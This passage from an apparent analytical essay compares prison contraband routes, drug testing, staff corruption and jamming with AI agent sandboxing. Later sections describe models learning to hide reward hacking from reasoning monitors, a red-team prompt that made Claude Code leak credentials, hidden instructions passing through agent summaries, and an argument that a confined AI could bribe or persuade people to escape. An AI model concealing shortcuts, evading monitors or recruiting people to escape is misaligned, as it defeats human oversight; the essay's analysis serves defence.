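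Parcels also differ in size. If each parcel that moves carries twice as much as before, the 30 that move carry as much as 60 old ones, and closing the route increases total supply by the equivalent of ten old parcels. In general, the net fall in supply is the amount blocked multiplied by (1 − *mr*), where *m* is the share of parcels that move and *r* is the size of a new parcel relative to an old one. When *r* is 2, closing the route increases supply if more than half the parcels move.

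A rise in drone flights after a prison buys a scanner is weak evidence that smugglers switched routes, because drones might have become more common anyway. The evidence would be stronger if flights rose more at prisons with new scanners than at similar prisons without them, and if the drones carried the kinds of goods the scanners had been catching. To estimate how much had moved, a researcher would also need to know the total supply, which can't be determined from counts of contraband found.

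### The £100 million programme in England and Wales

The British government announced a £100 million prison security programme in August 2019. Its designers expected that blocking one route would shift supply to others, so they tried to limit this by closing several at once. Ramzan, Harries and colleagues evaluated the results for the Ministry of Justice in *Security Investment Programme (SIP)* (2024).

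Besides the body scanners in 74 closed men's prisons, the programme gave 42 prisons airport-style gate security, with archway metal detectors, hand-held wands, drug dogs and extra staff. Seven more got a reduced version because rebuilding their gates would have cost too much. Forty-five prisons got machines that test mail for traces of drugs, and four regional search teams got phone-detection equipment. The programme also paid for work against staff corruption. But the gate security, scanners and mail machines could not stop drones or parcels thrown over the wall.

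Ramzan and colleagues could not measure the programme's impact in the usual way. The government had installed the equipment across the closed men's prisons without first piloting the whole package, because the funding required a quick rollout, so there were no similar prisons without the programme to compare. They also had no consistent measure of how much contraband entered any prison.

The evaluation therefore relied mainly on interviews and focus groups with 183 people, 31 of them prisoners, at 12 prisons in late 2022 and early 2023. It also used a survey of prison staff about corruption and a briefing from the prison service's intelligence analysts. People who work or live in a prison may notice a change that doesn't appear in the statistics, but they can't easily tell what caused it.

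When the prison service asked prisons how often they used the new gate security, some said all the time and others said never. Researchers could still, in principle, have compared the two groups, but prisons often failed to use the equipment because they were short of staff, which could affect smuggling in other ways. By March 2023, 42 percent of the support staff who typically run prison gates had been in their jobs for less than two years, up from 27 percent three years earlier.

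Staff and the intelligence analysts reported more drones and more parcels thrown over walls, the routes that the programme had left open. The analysts also noticed more phones hidden in parcels of prisoners' property. They thought the scanners, which are particularly good at showing metal objects, might have displaced phones to this route, but they called this only a realistic possibility. It is a more specific clue than the general increase in drones, because it concerns the goods that the scanners catch best.

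The pandemic may also explain much of the change. The government installed most of the equipment while Covid restrictions kept visitors out and reduced movement between prisons. The analysts were almost certain that the restrictions had suppressed several smuggling routes and sent suppliers looking for others. Ramzan and colleagues judged that Covid had probably reduced smuggling through the gate and reception more than the programme had.

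Interviewees also disagreed about whether the new routes had made up for the old ones. Some staff reported fewer drugs, which they said had led to more prisoners in withdrawal and more fights over the drugs that remained. Others saw little change in the amount of contraband. Both accounts may be accurate, since a prison beside a public road is easier to throw things into than one surrounded by fields. The researchers add that smugglers had more time to find new routes at prisons that got the equipment earlier.

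### Drone sightings

Prisons in England and Wales have recorded these numbers of drone incidents in the past three years.

| Year to March | Drone incidents | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,196 | – |
| 2025 | 1,712 | +43% |
| 2026 | 1,497 | −13% |

Staff record an incident when they see a drone, but not when they only hear one, and three drones seen at once count as one incident. The total includes drones apparently used to photograph the prison. HMPPS warns that a rise may reflect more focused reporting. The same caution applies to a fall, since officers can't record flights they don't see.

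The 43 percent rise doesn't fit either of the evaluation's explanations very well. The government had finished installing the scanners and gate security by March 2022, and the main pandemic restrictions had also ended by then. Displacement can develop slowly as smugglers learn, but drones have also improved, regardless of gate security. The government's press release *Counter-drone efforts rise as prison sightings revealed* (2025) describes a £6,000 drone that officers recovered in an operation at Wandsworth prison in London. It could fly for 40 minutes and carry four loads at a time. A prisoner can hide only a small amount inside his body, which is why some staff in the evaluation thought body scanners were the least important of the new physical measures. If smugglers replaced these prisoners with drones, supply could rise even with fewer deliveries.

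The same press release mentions £40 million of spending on prison security that year, including netting and reinforced windows, and another £900,000 for work against drones. Drone incidents then fell by 13 percent. The netting may have discouraged pilots, or they may have become harder to spot. Drug finds rose by 1 percent in the same year, so there is no clear sign that fewer drone sightings meant fewer drugs, although drug finds are also a poor measure of supply.

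### When visits stopped in 2020

In March 2020, prisons in England and Wales stopped social visits because of Covid, closing a major route everywhere within days. This could have been a good test of whether supply shifts to other routes, but the prison service suspended random drug testing in April and only partly resumed it from September. Those tests were the best measure of how many prisoners were taking drugs.

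The fall in drug finds during the pandemic doesn't necessarily mean that fewer drugs were getting into prisons, because weapon finds fell too. Incidents of weapon finds fell by 36 percent, from 11,267 in the year to March 2020 to 7,178 in the following year. Prisoners make many of their weapons from things already in the prison, so the loss of visitors is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. Prisoners were locked in their cells for most of the day, where they had less chance to meet enemies, and officers may have searched less. Whatever reduced the weapon finds could also have reduced the drug finds.

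Texas stopped visits that March too, and had just restricted what people could send to prisoners by post. A year later, the news organisations The Marshall Project and The Texas Tribune reported that drugs were still getting in. Visits and letters were therefore not the only important routes, but the reporting doesn't show how much of the supply had moved. Drugs that staff were already bringing in before the pandemic would have kept arriving even if no supply had shifted to other routes.

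### Drugs that the tests missed

Random drug tests can change which drugs prisoners take as well as how many prisoners take them. In England and Wales, the prison service is meant to test a random 5 percent of prisoners each month, or 10 percent in prisons with fewer than 400 people. The test detects only the drugs that the laboratory looks for, and it detects some for longer than others. Cannabis can remain detectable in urine for weeks after heavy use, but heroin usually for only a few days, so a prisoner who wants to avoid a positive test has a reason to choose heroin, the more dangerous drug.

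Synthetic cannabinoids, often called spice, gave prisoners another way to avoid detection. These manufactured chemicals act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, often much more strongly. Manufacturers can alter the molecule slightly, and a test designed for the old version may miss the new one. HMPPS says its random tests could not identify two new psychoactive compounds that were circulating in prisons in 2018–19 and 2019–20. It could not draw conclusions about the level of drug misuse in those years, and it has since shortened the time needed to add new compounds to its tests.

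Fewer prisoners may test positive even when just as many take drugs. Suppose 200 of a prison's 1,000 prisoners take drugs, 150 of them a drug that the test detects and 50 a drug that it misses. If 90 of the 150 switch to a drug that the test misses, the positive rate falls from 15 to 6 percent, but 200 prisoners still take drugs. The prison may be worse off, because the new drug may be stronger and doctors may know less about it.

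It is harder to establish that testing caused prisoners in Britain to switch to synthetic cannabinoids. Testing gave them an incentive to switch, but the drugs were also cheap, strong and easy to conceal on paper, so they might have spread without it. Every prison in the system used random tests, so there was again no comparison group.

Incidents involving psychoactive substances rose by 12 percent to 7,772 in the year to March 2026, while those involving Class B drugs, the legal category that includes cannabis, fell by 8 percent to 7,063. This looks like substitution, but the changes could come partly from how officers classified what they found, because some synthetic cannabinoids are themselves Class B drugs and the type of drug was unknown in another 7,898 incidents.

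### Mail that arrives as a copy

An ordinary letter can carry many doses of synthetic cannabinoids, because they can be dissolved and soaked into paper. The British programme used trace-detection machines to test the paper for drugs. Some of the staff and prisoners cited by Ramzan and colleagues thought the machines had kept drugs out. Other staff preferred the old equipment, complaining that samples were harder to take with the new machines and that they gave false positives. Like urine tests, the machines can also miss new compounds, because they have to recognise a drug to detect it.

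Giving prisoners a photocopy or scan of each letter avoids the problem, because it no longer matters which chemical was on the original. Some British prisons were already photocopying social mail before the programme began. In 2018, Pennsylvania went further and had people send their letters to a company in Florida, which scans them and forwards the copies. But all prisoners who get mail, including the large majority whose letters carried no drugs, lose the chance to keep originals such as a child's drawing.

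Pennsylvania's change is a poor test of how well mail scanning works. The state introduced it after locking down all its prisons, along with other measures including body scanners and drone detection. Any of these could have reduced drug use, and Pennsylvania had no unaffected prisons for comparison. A useful trial would have started scanning mail at some prisons several months before others and tested prisoners for drugs in both groups.

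Prisons can't treat confidential legal mail in the same way, so some British prisons issue barcodes for approved legal correspondents to put on their envelopes. Once ordinary post becomes less useful to smugglers, the barcodes make it harder for them to pass it off as a lawyer's letter. But a barcode, like a phone call to the law firm, checks only the sender.

### Phones and the new American rule

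Prisons have three main ways to deal with phones that get past their searches. They can use signal detectors to locate a phone, but an officer then has to go and get it. They can install a managed access system, a local mobile network that captures calls inside the prison, connects approved phones and refuses the rest. Or they can jam the signals by transmitting interference on the frequencies phones use, so no phone in the area works.

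On 19 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications in the United States, voted unanimously to let state and local prisons use jammers, which had been illegal for them. Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *FCC Approves State Prison Cellphone Jamming To Curb Contraband* (2026) reports that the vote ended a restriction nearly a century old. According to Neenan's *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (2026), the order creates a new category of unauthorised wireless signals that covers contraband phones.

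Before a prison can use a jammer under the rule, the corrections department must apply for that prison separately, describe how the equipment will work and show through testing that it won't disrupt legitimate services outside. Bosch (2026), in *FCC Approves Cellphone Jamming in State and Local Prisons*, adds that the department must notify nearby communities before on-site testing and again before deployment. In its original proposal, the FCC (2025) also wanted to put jammers through its equipment approval process and limit their use to correctional facilities.

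These safeguards address the main objection to jamming, that the radio waves can spread beyond the prison. Commissioner Anna Gomez voted for the rule but worried that jamming could accidentally disrupt emergency calls and home security systems. Wireless companies had traditionally opposed jamming and supported managed access, according to Communications Daily's *Call Jamming FNPRM Likely Just the Start of a Complicated Proceeding* (2025).

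*Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that a jammer may look cheaper than a managed network only because its price leaves out the harm to law-abiding people nearby whose calls fail. ITIF thinks it is fairer to compare the managed network with a jammer precise enough to affect only the prison, which could be much more expensive. The FCC's testing requirement goes some way towards this comparison, because a prison must now show that it can contain the interference.

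Unlike gate searches, jamming stops a phone from making calls whether it came with a visitor, in a parcel or by drone, so smugglers gain little by changing routes. Anthropic's repair to Claude Cowork works in a similar way, since a stranger's credential may still get into the sandbox but is useless there. Prisoners who lose their phones may still send messages in other ways, including on the prison's own phones. Prisoner advocates say the high price of official calls is one reason people want contraband phones.

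Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, predicted that jamming would make "a dramatic difference". The way the rule works should make this possible to check, because South Carolina plans to seek approval one prison at a time, probably starting with Broad River Correctional Institution. If the state records phone finds, drone flights and assaults in the same way everywhere, it can compare prisons that are already jamming with those still waiting for approval. The British programme had no such comparison group. South Carolina would have to avoid choosing its worst prisons first, or allow for the possibility that they would have improved without jamming.

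### How much usually moves

Research on crime outside prisons gives more reason for optimism about blocking a route than the prison cases do. In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting, for example with better locks or lighting. They found displacement, in which crime shifts to other places or forms, in 26 percent of the 574 observations where it could be examined. In 27 percent they found the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or forms that the measure had not targeted.

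The 26 percent figure is the share of observations that showed any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The reviewers also found that when crime did move to other places, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

This makes sense if changing routes takes effort, money or skill. A woman who has brought her brother tobacco on visits may not know anyone with a drone or be willing to risk a more serious offence. An organised gang can change routes much more easily. The share of smuggling that moves to another route should therefore depend on who was using the blocked one, and a scanner might end most amateur smuggling while barely affecting professionals.

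Prisons may still do worse than the average in that review. Most of the evaluations covered crimes outside prison, such as burglary and car theft, where an offender who finds one house locked may give up. Prisoners who depend on a drug will pay more when it becomes scarce, and the higher price gives someone a reason to open a new route. Treatment that reduces demand avoids this problem because it doesn't push up the price.

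Blocking a route can be worthwhile even if much of the contraband moves to other routes. In the three-route example, closing the visitors' route blocked 50 parcels, but 60 percent of them moved, so the total supply fell by only 20. If the closure costs £10,000 a month, the prison spends £500 for each parcel it keeps out, rather than the £200 it would calculate by counting every blocked parcel. The governor may still think the money well spent, but should compare £500 with the cost of the alternatives.

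### Training pressure on written reasoning

An agent in a sandbox can also switch routes. If a developer blocks the package manager during the delivery-fee repair, the agent may copy the library's code from a web page or write its own replacement, with new faults. The extra effort deters an amateur smuggler but hardly matters to an agent, so more of the agent's blocked attempts may switch to another route. But the developer has two advantages over a prison governor. The sandbox can start with every outside connection closed, whereas a prison can't close the air above it. The developer can also run the same job 1,000 times with the block and 1,000 times without it, so each control can be tested against a comparison group.

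These counts are useful only if the developer can see what the agent did. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it finds a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might make a test pass without fixing the bug the test was meant to catch. Developers can easily spot this if the model writes that it is about to do it.

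Training can also act directly on the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run of this kind that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

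Suppose the model at first takes 1,000 shortcuts, mentioning 888 and taking 112 silently. If the total grew by 26 percent, as the features typical of shortcuts did, the model would end up taking 1,260, mentioning about 801 and taking about 459 silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Suspicious wording fell much further than that, perhaps because the model said less about each shortcut. A monitor that only searched for such wording would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

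Google also had a rough comparison group. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model became better at earning rewards.

Google's run closely resembles the prison drug testing example, where the positive rate fell from 15 to 6 percent because prisoners moved to drugs that the test missed. The model moved towards shortcuts that a reader of its reasoning would miss. Both systems put pressure on what the inspector could detect, so they rewarded avoiding detection as well as behaving well.

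A prisoner knows about the test and decides to switch drugs, whereas the model need not have decided to hide anything. Training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. If reasoning that mentions a shortcut scores worse than reasoning that doesn't, the mentions will become rarer whether or not the model has any notion that its reasoning is being checked. The deterrence model in the previous section depends on guesses about the chance of getting caught, so it doesn't explain Google's result.

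When a new drug appears, a laboratory can add it to the test panel, and the chemical will be in the urine whatever the prisoner says. A model's written reasoning is more like the prisoner's own account of what he has taken. Once training has taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, even a better reader may find no sign of them. The developer then has to look for the shortcuts in the code, which is slower and may still miss a clever one.

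Other kinds of training pressure can hide shortcuts too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that trained openly available models in settings where they could cheat. In the runs that included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is possibly because the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty favoured reasoning that looked ordinary. If so, leaving the reasoning out of the scoring removes one cause of concealment but doesn't guarantee that a model will report its shortcuts.

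A developer can read the reasoning without scoring it. A prison could do something similar by testing its sewage, which would show roughly how much of each drug prisoners were using without identifying anyone to punish, so no individual prisoner would have a reason to switch drugs. But the prison would still have to test and search people to find out who needed treatment and who was selling. A developer can more easily keep monitoring separate from punishment, by using the reasoning only as evidence and applying penalties to the finished code.

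## Staff, visitors and outside helpers

Much of a prison's contraband comes in with people who have permission to enter. Officers, nurses, teachers, contractors and visitors come through the gate every day, and a prison can't run without most of them. Keeping contraband out therefore depends on the people who enter and the people who search them.

### Which routes officials worry about

In the survey of 301 American prisons, Peterson and colleagues asked how much of a problem each way in had been during 2018.

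| Entry point | Not a problem | Somewhat of a problem | A big problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 12% | 50% | 38% |
| Letters and packages | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Security staff | 28% | 65% | 6% |
| Other staff | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Prisoners returning to the prison | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| Items thrown or flown over the fence | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Volunteers | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Vendors and contractors | 78% | 22% | 1% |

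Seven in ten prisons acknowledged some problem with their security staff, but nearly all of those chose the milder answer. The respondents were prison officials rating their own colleagues, and they had less reason to play down smuggling by visitors. The question also didn't cover amounts. An officer who brings in a large package every week may cause no incidents and still bring in more contraband than 50 visitors who each carry a little and cause one incident.

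New York City's jails give some idea of what staff can bring in, because they banned visitors from spring 2020 through most of 2021. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Contraband Smuggling in the City's Jails* (2024) counts 309 finds in 2019, 778 in 2020 and 707 in 2021. The department investigates corruption in city agencies and is separate from the Department of Correction, which runs the jails. Large surprise sweeps don't seem to explain the increase, since the jails carried out only four in 2020 and one in 2021. (Finds rose again to 1,361 in 2022, but that year there were 83 sweeps.)

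The investigators think staff brought in a significant part of the contraband during the ban on visits, though some may have come through the mail, which was still open. They found that an employee could carry in hundreds of drug-soaked sheets of paper at once, while a prisoner might get one or two through the post. In testimony at a federal trial in Brooklyn, quoted by Corrections1, an investigator said that detainees who want drugs smuggled in "usually use officers and civilian staff".

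The counts are unreliable, because some of the finds were presumably just paper. In a separate study, the department found that 85 percent of mailed items that had tested positive for fentanyl in the jails' quick tests were negative in a laboratory.

### Why staff smuggle

Peterson and colleagues cite earlier research in which some staff earned hundreds of dollars for each phone they brought in. Others had formed inappropriate relationships with prisoners, or prisoners had bribed or coerced them. The research also links smuggling by guards to low pay, high turnover, weak supervision, and poor recruitment and training.

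*DOI Report Finds Security Breaches at Rikers Island* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2014) describes how the payments worked in several cases. A prisoner's friends or relatives outside bought and packed the goods, met an officer away from the jail, and paid him to carry them in. Investigators traced nearly $11,000 in wire transfers from a prisoner's girlfriend to one officer. They estimated that an employee would earn about $600 per package, so one a week would add about $31,000 a year to his salary.

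They also estimated that the courier would get $3,600 for six such packages, which would sell for more than $22,000 inside. The courier's share is about a sixth, so the sellers could pay him much more and still make money. That margin matters when a prison closes other routes. British intelligence analysts told Ramzan and colleagues that such closures increase the financial incentive for staff, and had done so during the pandemic.

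Debt and other money troubles make an offer harder to refuse. The analysts thought the rising cost of living was almost certainly affecting prison staff, and saw a realistic possibility that it would make some of them, especially the lower paid, easier to corrupt. Once an officer has done one small favour, the prisoner may later threaten to report it. The informal bargains that officers make with prisoners to keep a wing quiet carry this risk.

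Staff can also approach prisoners first. Investigators looked into a nurse at Rikers Island after an allegation that he had given a prisoner his phone number and told him to call if he needed anything. They found that the nurse had smuggled goods in for a fee at least nine times.

### What British staff thought of the counter-corruption work

The British security programme tackled corruption in two ways. It used training sessions, posters and local managers to teach staff to recognise and resist attempts to corrupt them. It also investigated corrupt staff and built cases for court.

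Ramzan and colleagues report that 69 percent of staff who answered the evaluation's survey said they had become better at identifying corruption over the previous two years, and 62 percent said they better understood how to protect themselves from it. Eighty-two percent were confident that the service would take a report seriously.

But only 39 percent had been invited to a training session on corruption, so at least three in ten respondents must have improved, or felt they had, without one. The posters, local managers and two more years in the job may have helped. Of those who did attend, 71 percent called the session very or extremely useful.

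The interviews were less favourable. Some staff said the service was removing more corrupt colleagues, and that prosecuting prisoners who corrupted staff had made other prisoners less willing to try. Other staff thought investigations had been more efficient before the programme, and complained that nobody told them what had happened to their reports. In the survey, 35 percent of respondents thought the consequences for corrupt staff were inappropriate, mostly because they thought the punishment was too light.

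Intelligence reports about staff increased, but the evaluators couldn't separate reports of corruption from those about conflicts of interest and professional standards. Even a clear rise in corruption reports would have been ambiguous, for the same reason as a rise in finds. The analysts said staff were still smuggling contraband and were hiding it in much the same ways as before.

Staff also disagreed about the new gate security. An officer under pressure from a prisoner can refuse more easily if he can say that the gate would catch him. But a gate that stops visitors makes an officer who is willing to smuggle more valuable to prisoners. Both effects depend on whether the gate catches officers, which surveys can't establish.

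### Undercover at the staff gate

In a 2014 test, a New York City investigator dressed as a correction officer and carried heroin, marijuana, prescription drugs, vodka and a razor blade through the staff entrances of all six Rikers Island jails he tried.

The entrances had metal detectors and X-ray machines, but the detectors were set to different levels, and he set off the alarm at some jails and not at others. At one he set it off twice. When an officer asked him to empty his pockets, he said he already had, and the officer took his word for it. In another check, officers used a hand-held detector only on his belt, because he had told them it had set off the alarm. After the test, the investigators took him to one of the jails' own drug dogs, which found the drugs immediately.

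The New York City Department of Investigation found that the jails' entry procedures were too weak, since nothing at the gate could detect drugs, and that officers didn't follow them anyway. After the jails issued stricter rules on 1 September 2014, investigators watched about 900 staff arrive over 15 shift changes. They saw some improvement, but officers were still letting in colleagues who had not cleared the metal detector.

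In September 2017 the Department of Investigation tested security again, at jails in Manhattan and Brooklyn, as it describes in *DOI Report Finds Serious Security Lapses at Two Correction Department Facilities* (2018). A uniformed investigator went through three entrances with scalpel blades and drugs in his pockets. He set off the metal detector at every one, but nobody searched him. One officer asked whether he had any weapons or drugs, and he said no.

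That makes nine successful entries in nine attempts. If the gates had caught even 28 percent of staff carrying contraband, nine successes in a row would have happened only about one time in 20. The real detection rate for someone in an officer's uniform was probably lower. This calculation treats the nine attempts as independent, and it doesn't apply to visitors, whom the officers may have searched more carefully.

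The New York City Department of Investigation suggested that officers were lenient because they might screen colleagues at the gate one day and depend on them for protection in a housing unit the next. Few people in that position would want to accuse a colleague of smuggling, or even make him take off his boots. The department recommended a separate screening unit, ideally of staff who weren't uniformed officers.

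By 2024 the jails were using drug dogs at staff entrances and bringing in screeners from other jails, but the screeners were still uniformed officers. The New York City Department of Investigation found that staff were evading the checks in many of the same ways as before. It and its partners had arrested about 38 employees, contractors and volunteers over smuggling since 2018. The Department of Investigation's *Former Civilian Program Counselor at City Department of Correction Sentenced* (2026) reports that a counsellor who took bribes to smuggle contraband into Rikers Island was sentenced to three months.

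### Eighty-five nights at Clinton

On 6 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York State. Police killed Matt after a three-week search, and shot and recaptured Sweat.

The state's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, published her findings a year later. WAMC (2016), a public radio station, reported that staff had not searched employees' belongings on entry as required, which allowed an employee, Joyce Mitchell, to bring in some of the tools the men used. The inspector general called Mitchell's relationships with the prisoners "grossly inappropriate" and found that nobody had supervised her properly. AP also reported that cell searches had long been inadequate and night counts negligent.

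Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell working on the escape, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016). Suppose officers counted the prisoners once a night, and each count had only a 5 percent chance of revealing that he was gone. If the counts were independent, the chance of missing him on all 85 nights would be 0.95 to the power 85, or about 1.3 percent. Either the counts were even worse than that or, more likely, they were not independent because officers made the same mistake every night, in which case repeating the count did little to make it more reliable.

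Mitchell could help the men only because several other controls had failed too. A proper bag search might have stopped the tools, a cell search might have found them, and a count should have revealed the empty bed. The staff responsible for each control may have seen it as less urgent because they assumed the others were working.

### Orders by phone

Some helpers never enter the prison. In June 2026, federal prosecutors in Georgia unsealed an indictment of 12 people over drone deliveries to ten federal prisons. ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026) reports that some of the accused were prisoners, who allegedly used mobile phones to schedule the drops. The group allegedly flew six drones and made at least 38 deliveries. WOKV, a Florida station, dates the alleged deliveries to between September 2023 and May 2026.

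Kovac (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the group allegedly kept its stock in a former daycare centre in Macon, and that one member was in contact with prisoners to arrange deliveries. The goods included drugs, weapons, saw blades and more phones. Officials called the case the largest federal prosecution of its kind. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations.

If the allegations are accurate, the group made little more than one delivery a month across ten prisons. An FBI official said the night sky above some prisons could "look like a small airport", so there must be many other pilots.

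Earlier cases followed a similar pattern. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2024) described two alleged networks of prisoners and outsiders who supplied state prisons in Georgia and used phones to coordinate their sales. Rowe (2026) reports in *Texas man sentenced to 25 years for smuggling meth into prisons* that a man pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that used drones to drop methamphetamine and phones at a Texas prison.

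Most of the people the authorities catch are outside the prison. In the year to June 2025, Georgia arrested 362 civilians and charged 120 prisoners over contraband deliveries, a state official told legislators in testimony reported by Rough Draft Atlanta. A phone is unusual contraband because it helps its owner get more. A prisoner with a phone can choose the goods, recruit a drone pilot and tell him when to come, so a prison that finds phones early may prevent deliveries that it would otherwise need a net or a drone detector to stop.

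### Reaching an agent through its user

An attacker can also reach an agent in a sandbox through the trusted people it deals with. In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee, asking in effect "can you run this for me?", and attached a prompt ready to paste. The employee pasted it, and Claude Code leaked a file of credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

The figure of 24 in 25 measures what the agent did once the employee had started it. The researcher tricked one employee and then repeated the prompt, so the exercise doesn't show how many employees would have fallen for the email.

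Anthropic explains that its training and monitoring rely on what the user seems to want, so they had nothing to detect here. Claude treated the request as legitimate because of who made it, much as the officers in Brooklyn trusted a man because he wore the right uniform.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat. The company then added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A copy of a harmful prompt is as dangerous as the original, unlike a photograph of a confiscated knife, which prison staff can share safely.

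Agents can also trust one another too readily. For example, an agent may have a second agent read and summarize a web page that could contain hidden instructions, so that the first agent never sees the raw text. But if the first agent trusts the summary more than it would have trusted the page, because the summary came from its own side, it is more likely to follow any hidden instructions that survive. New York's gate officers trusted their colleagues for a similar reason.

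One way to avoid the problem is to give no person or program at the boundary the power to grant exceptions. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside was authorized to let it out. In Claude Code, by contrast, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run without that protection.

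The first version of Cowork also stopped working entirely whenever its virtual machine failed to start, so it couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. Prisons have the same problem with a gate that nobody may open early, because an ambulance will eventually need to get in.

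Standard isolation software held up while Anthropic's own additions failed. Anthropic's explanation is that skilled attackers have been testing the standard software for years, so its makers have already repaired many of the weaknesses, while the additions were new and hadn't been through that testing. New York's gates had a similar failure in 2017, when the metal detectors rang every time but the officers beside them did nothing. Still, Anthropic's conclusion rests on a handful of incidents at one company, and attackers who can get in through a weak part have little reason to try the strong ones.

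### Whether an agent could recruit people

A prisoner can also influence the people around him. *The El Chapo model of AI containment* (Said, 2023) uses imprisoned gang leaders to answer people who doubt that software confined to a computer could do much harm. Lucky Luciano controlled New York's harbour from a cell. The drug lord El Chapo ran his cartel from prison through other people, bribed nearly everyone there and eventually escaped. Said argues that an AI system could also bribe or threaten people to act for it.

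Said points out that El Chapo could speak to only a few outsiders, was not allowed to read the internet and was only one person, whereas an AI system may talk to anyone, search the web and run many copies of itself. Said thinks a powerful AI agent should be held under security at least as strict as that of the American prison that now holds El Chapo.

The gang leaders show that a confined person can act through others, but they had money, followers outside and a reputation for violence from before their arrest, which an agent in a sandbox doesn't have. In the scenario that Said borrows from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, companies have already put AI systems in charge of their finances and physical security, so those systems could bribe or threaten people. The agent repairing a shop's delivery fees has no money to offer unless someone gives it a payment credential, and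 the risk of bribery is a good reason not to give it one.

An AI agent doesn't need money to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to persuade someone to let it out of a sandbox, because researchers in such experiments tell the AI to persuade people.

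Asking for a donation is also different from asking an engineer to break a security rule, which could get her fired. But an agent may not need much skill at persuasion. Neither of New York's undercover investigators had to argue with anyone, and an agent that asks for a wider permission halfway through an urgent job has a plausible reason to want it. Even if the request is honest, the person reading it has to decide whether the job really needs the permission.

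### Comparing the remedies

A two-person rule requires two people to agree to an action, such as releasing a credential. It works well against corruption if neither person can choose the other. If two of a prison's 100 officers are corrupt and managers pair officers at random, the chance that any given pair is those two is one in 4,950. If officers pick their own partners, the corrupt ones can pick each other. New York's investigators found strong evidence in 2014 that three officers at one jail had conspired to smuggle.

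The rule helps much less with inattention. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, 13.6 percent refused a plainly dangerous command. Two such testers working independently would stop it about 25 percent of the time, and probably less often in practice, because each may assume the other has read it. A second approval is therefore best kept for a few important decisions, where approval fatigue is less of a problem.

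Rotation breaks up relationships before they become useful to a smuggler. New York's investigators recommended in 2013 that the jails rotate their gate staff frequently. In a later list of remedies, the New York City Department of Investigation applied the idea to prisoners. It proposed moving those with a record of smuggling from one housing area to another, and keeping a register of those who try to bribe staff. But a newly arrived officer doesn't know what is normal there. The British evaluation describes a similar trade-off with new recruits, who have less training but have also spent less time around people who might corrupt them.

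For an AI agent, the equivalent is a reviewer from another team or a checker that keeps no memory between jobs. Neither has seen the agent's arguments for an exception. Both also lack the agent's knowledge of the project, so they may block work that a regular reviewer would rightly allow.

Prisons that search staff apply the rules to trusted people too. In a sandbox, the equivalent is for limits on files and outgoing data to apply even when the request comes from the user, as it did in Anthropic's phishing exercise. These limits will sometimes stop a developer who has a good reason to send a file, and she will want a way round them.

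New York's investigators proposed two changes that would reduce the need to search officers. One was to remove unnecessary pockets from their uniforms, a small example of affordance removal. The other was to move staff lockers outside the gate so that officers could leave their own clothes and bags there. When an officer carries no bag, the colleague doing the search has less to overlook. Keeping credentials out of an AI agent's sandbox helps in the same way.

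Tests by outsiders don't block anything, but they showed that the gates in New York weren't working, although the written rules suggested they were. Such tests are easy to repeat on software. Anthropic ran one harmful prompt 25 times, while New York managed nine entries in three years. Reports from outsiders also revealed the Cowork upload flaw and the three startup flaws in Claude Code.

Someone then has to act on the results. In New York, the investigators who ran the tests had no authority over the gates. They recommended moving the lockers in 2014, 2018 and 2024. By 2018 the Department of Correction had moved them at two jails and said that each of the others would need its own building work. Anthropic controlled the software it had tested, so it could correct a fault in the program itself rather than separately in each place the program was used.

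## Why prisoners want contraband, and why agents cross boundaries

Redesigned razors, property lists, scanners and better gates make contraband harder to get, but prisoners still want it. Several sociologists have argued that this demand is part of how prisons work, and that staff can't keep order by control alone.

### The guard's bargain

Gresham Sykes studied the maximum-security state prison in Trenton, New Jersey, for *The Society of Captives* (1958). He argued that the guards' power, total on paper, was much weaker in practice. Prisoners outnumbered them and felt little duty to obey. Force was a poor way to get hundreds of men to meals and work every day, and men who had lost their freedom had little else to lose. Yet a guard's superiors judged him by whether his wing was quiet. So guards overlooked small breaches of the rules, and in return prisoners gave them little trouble.

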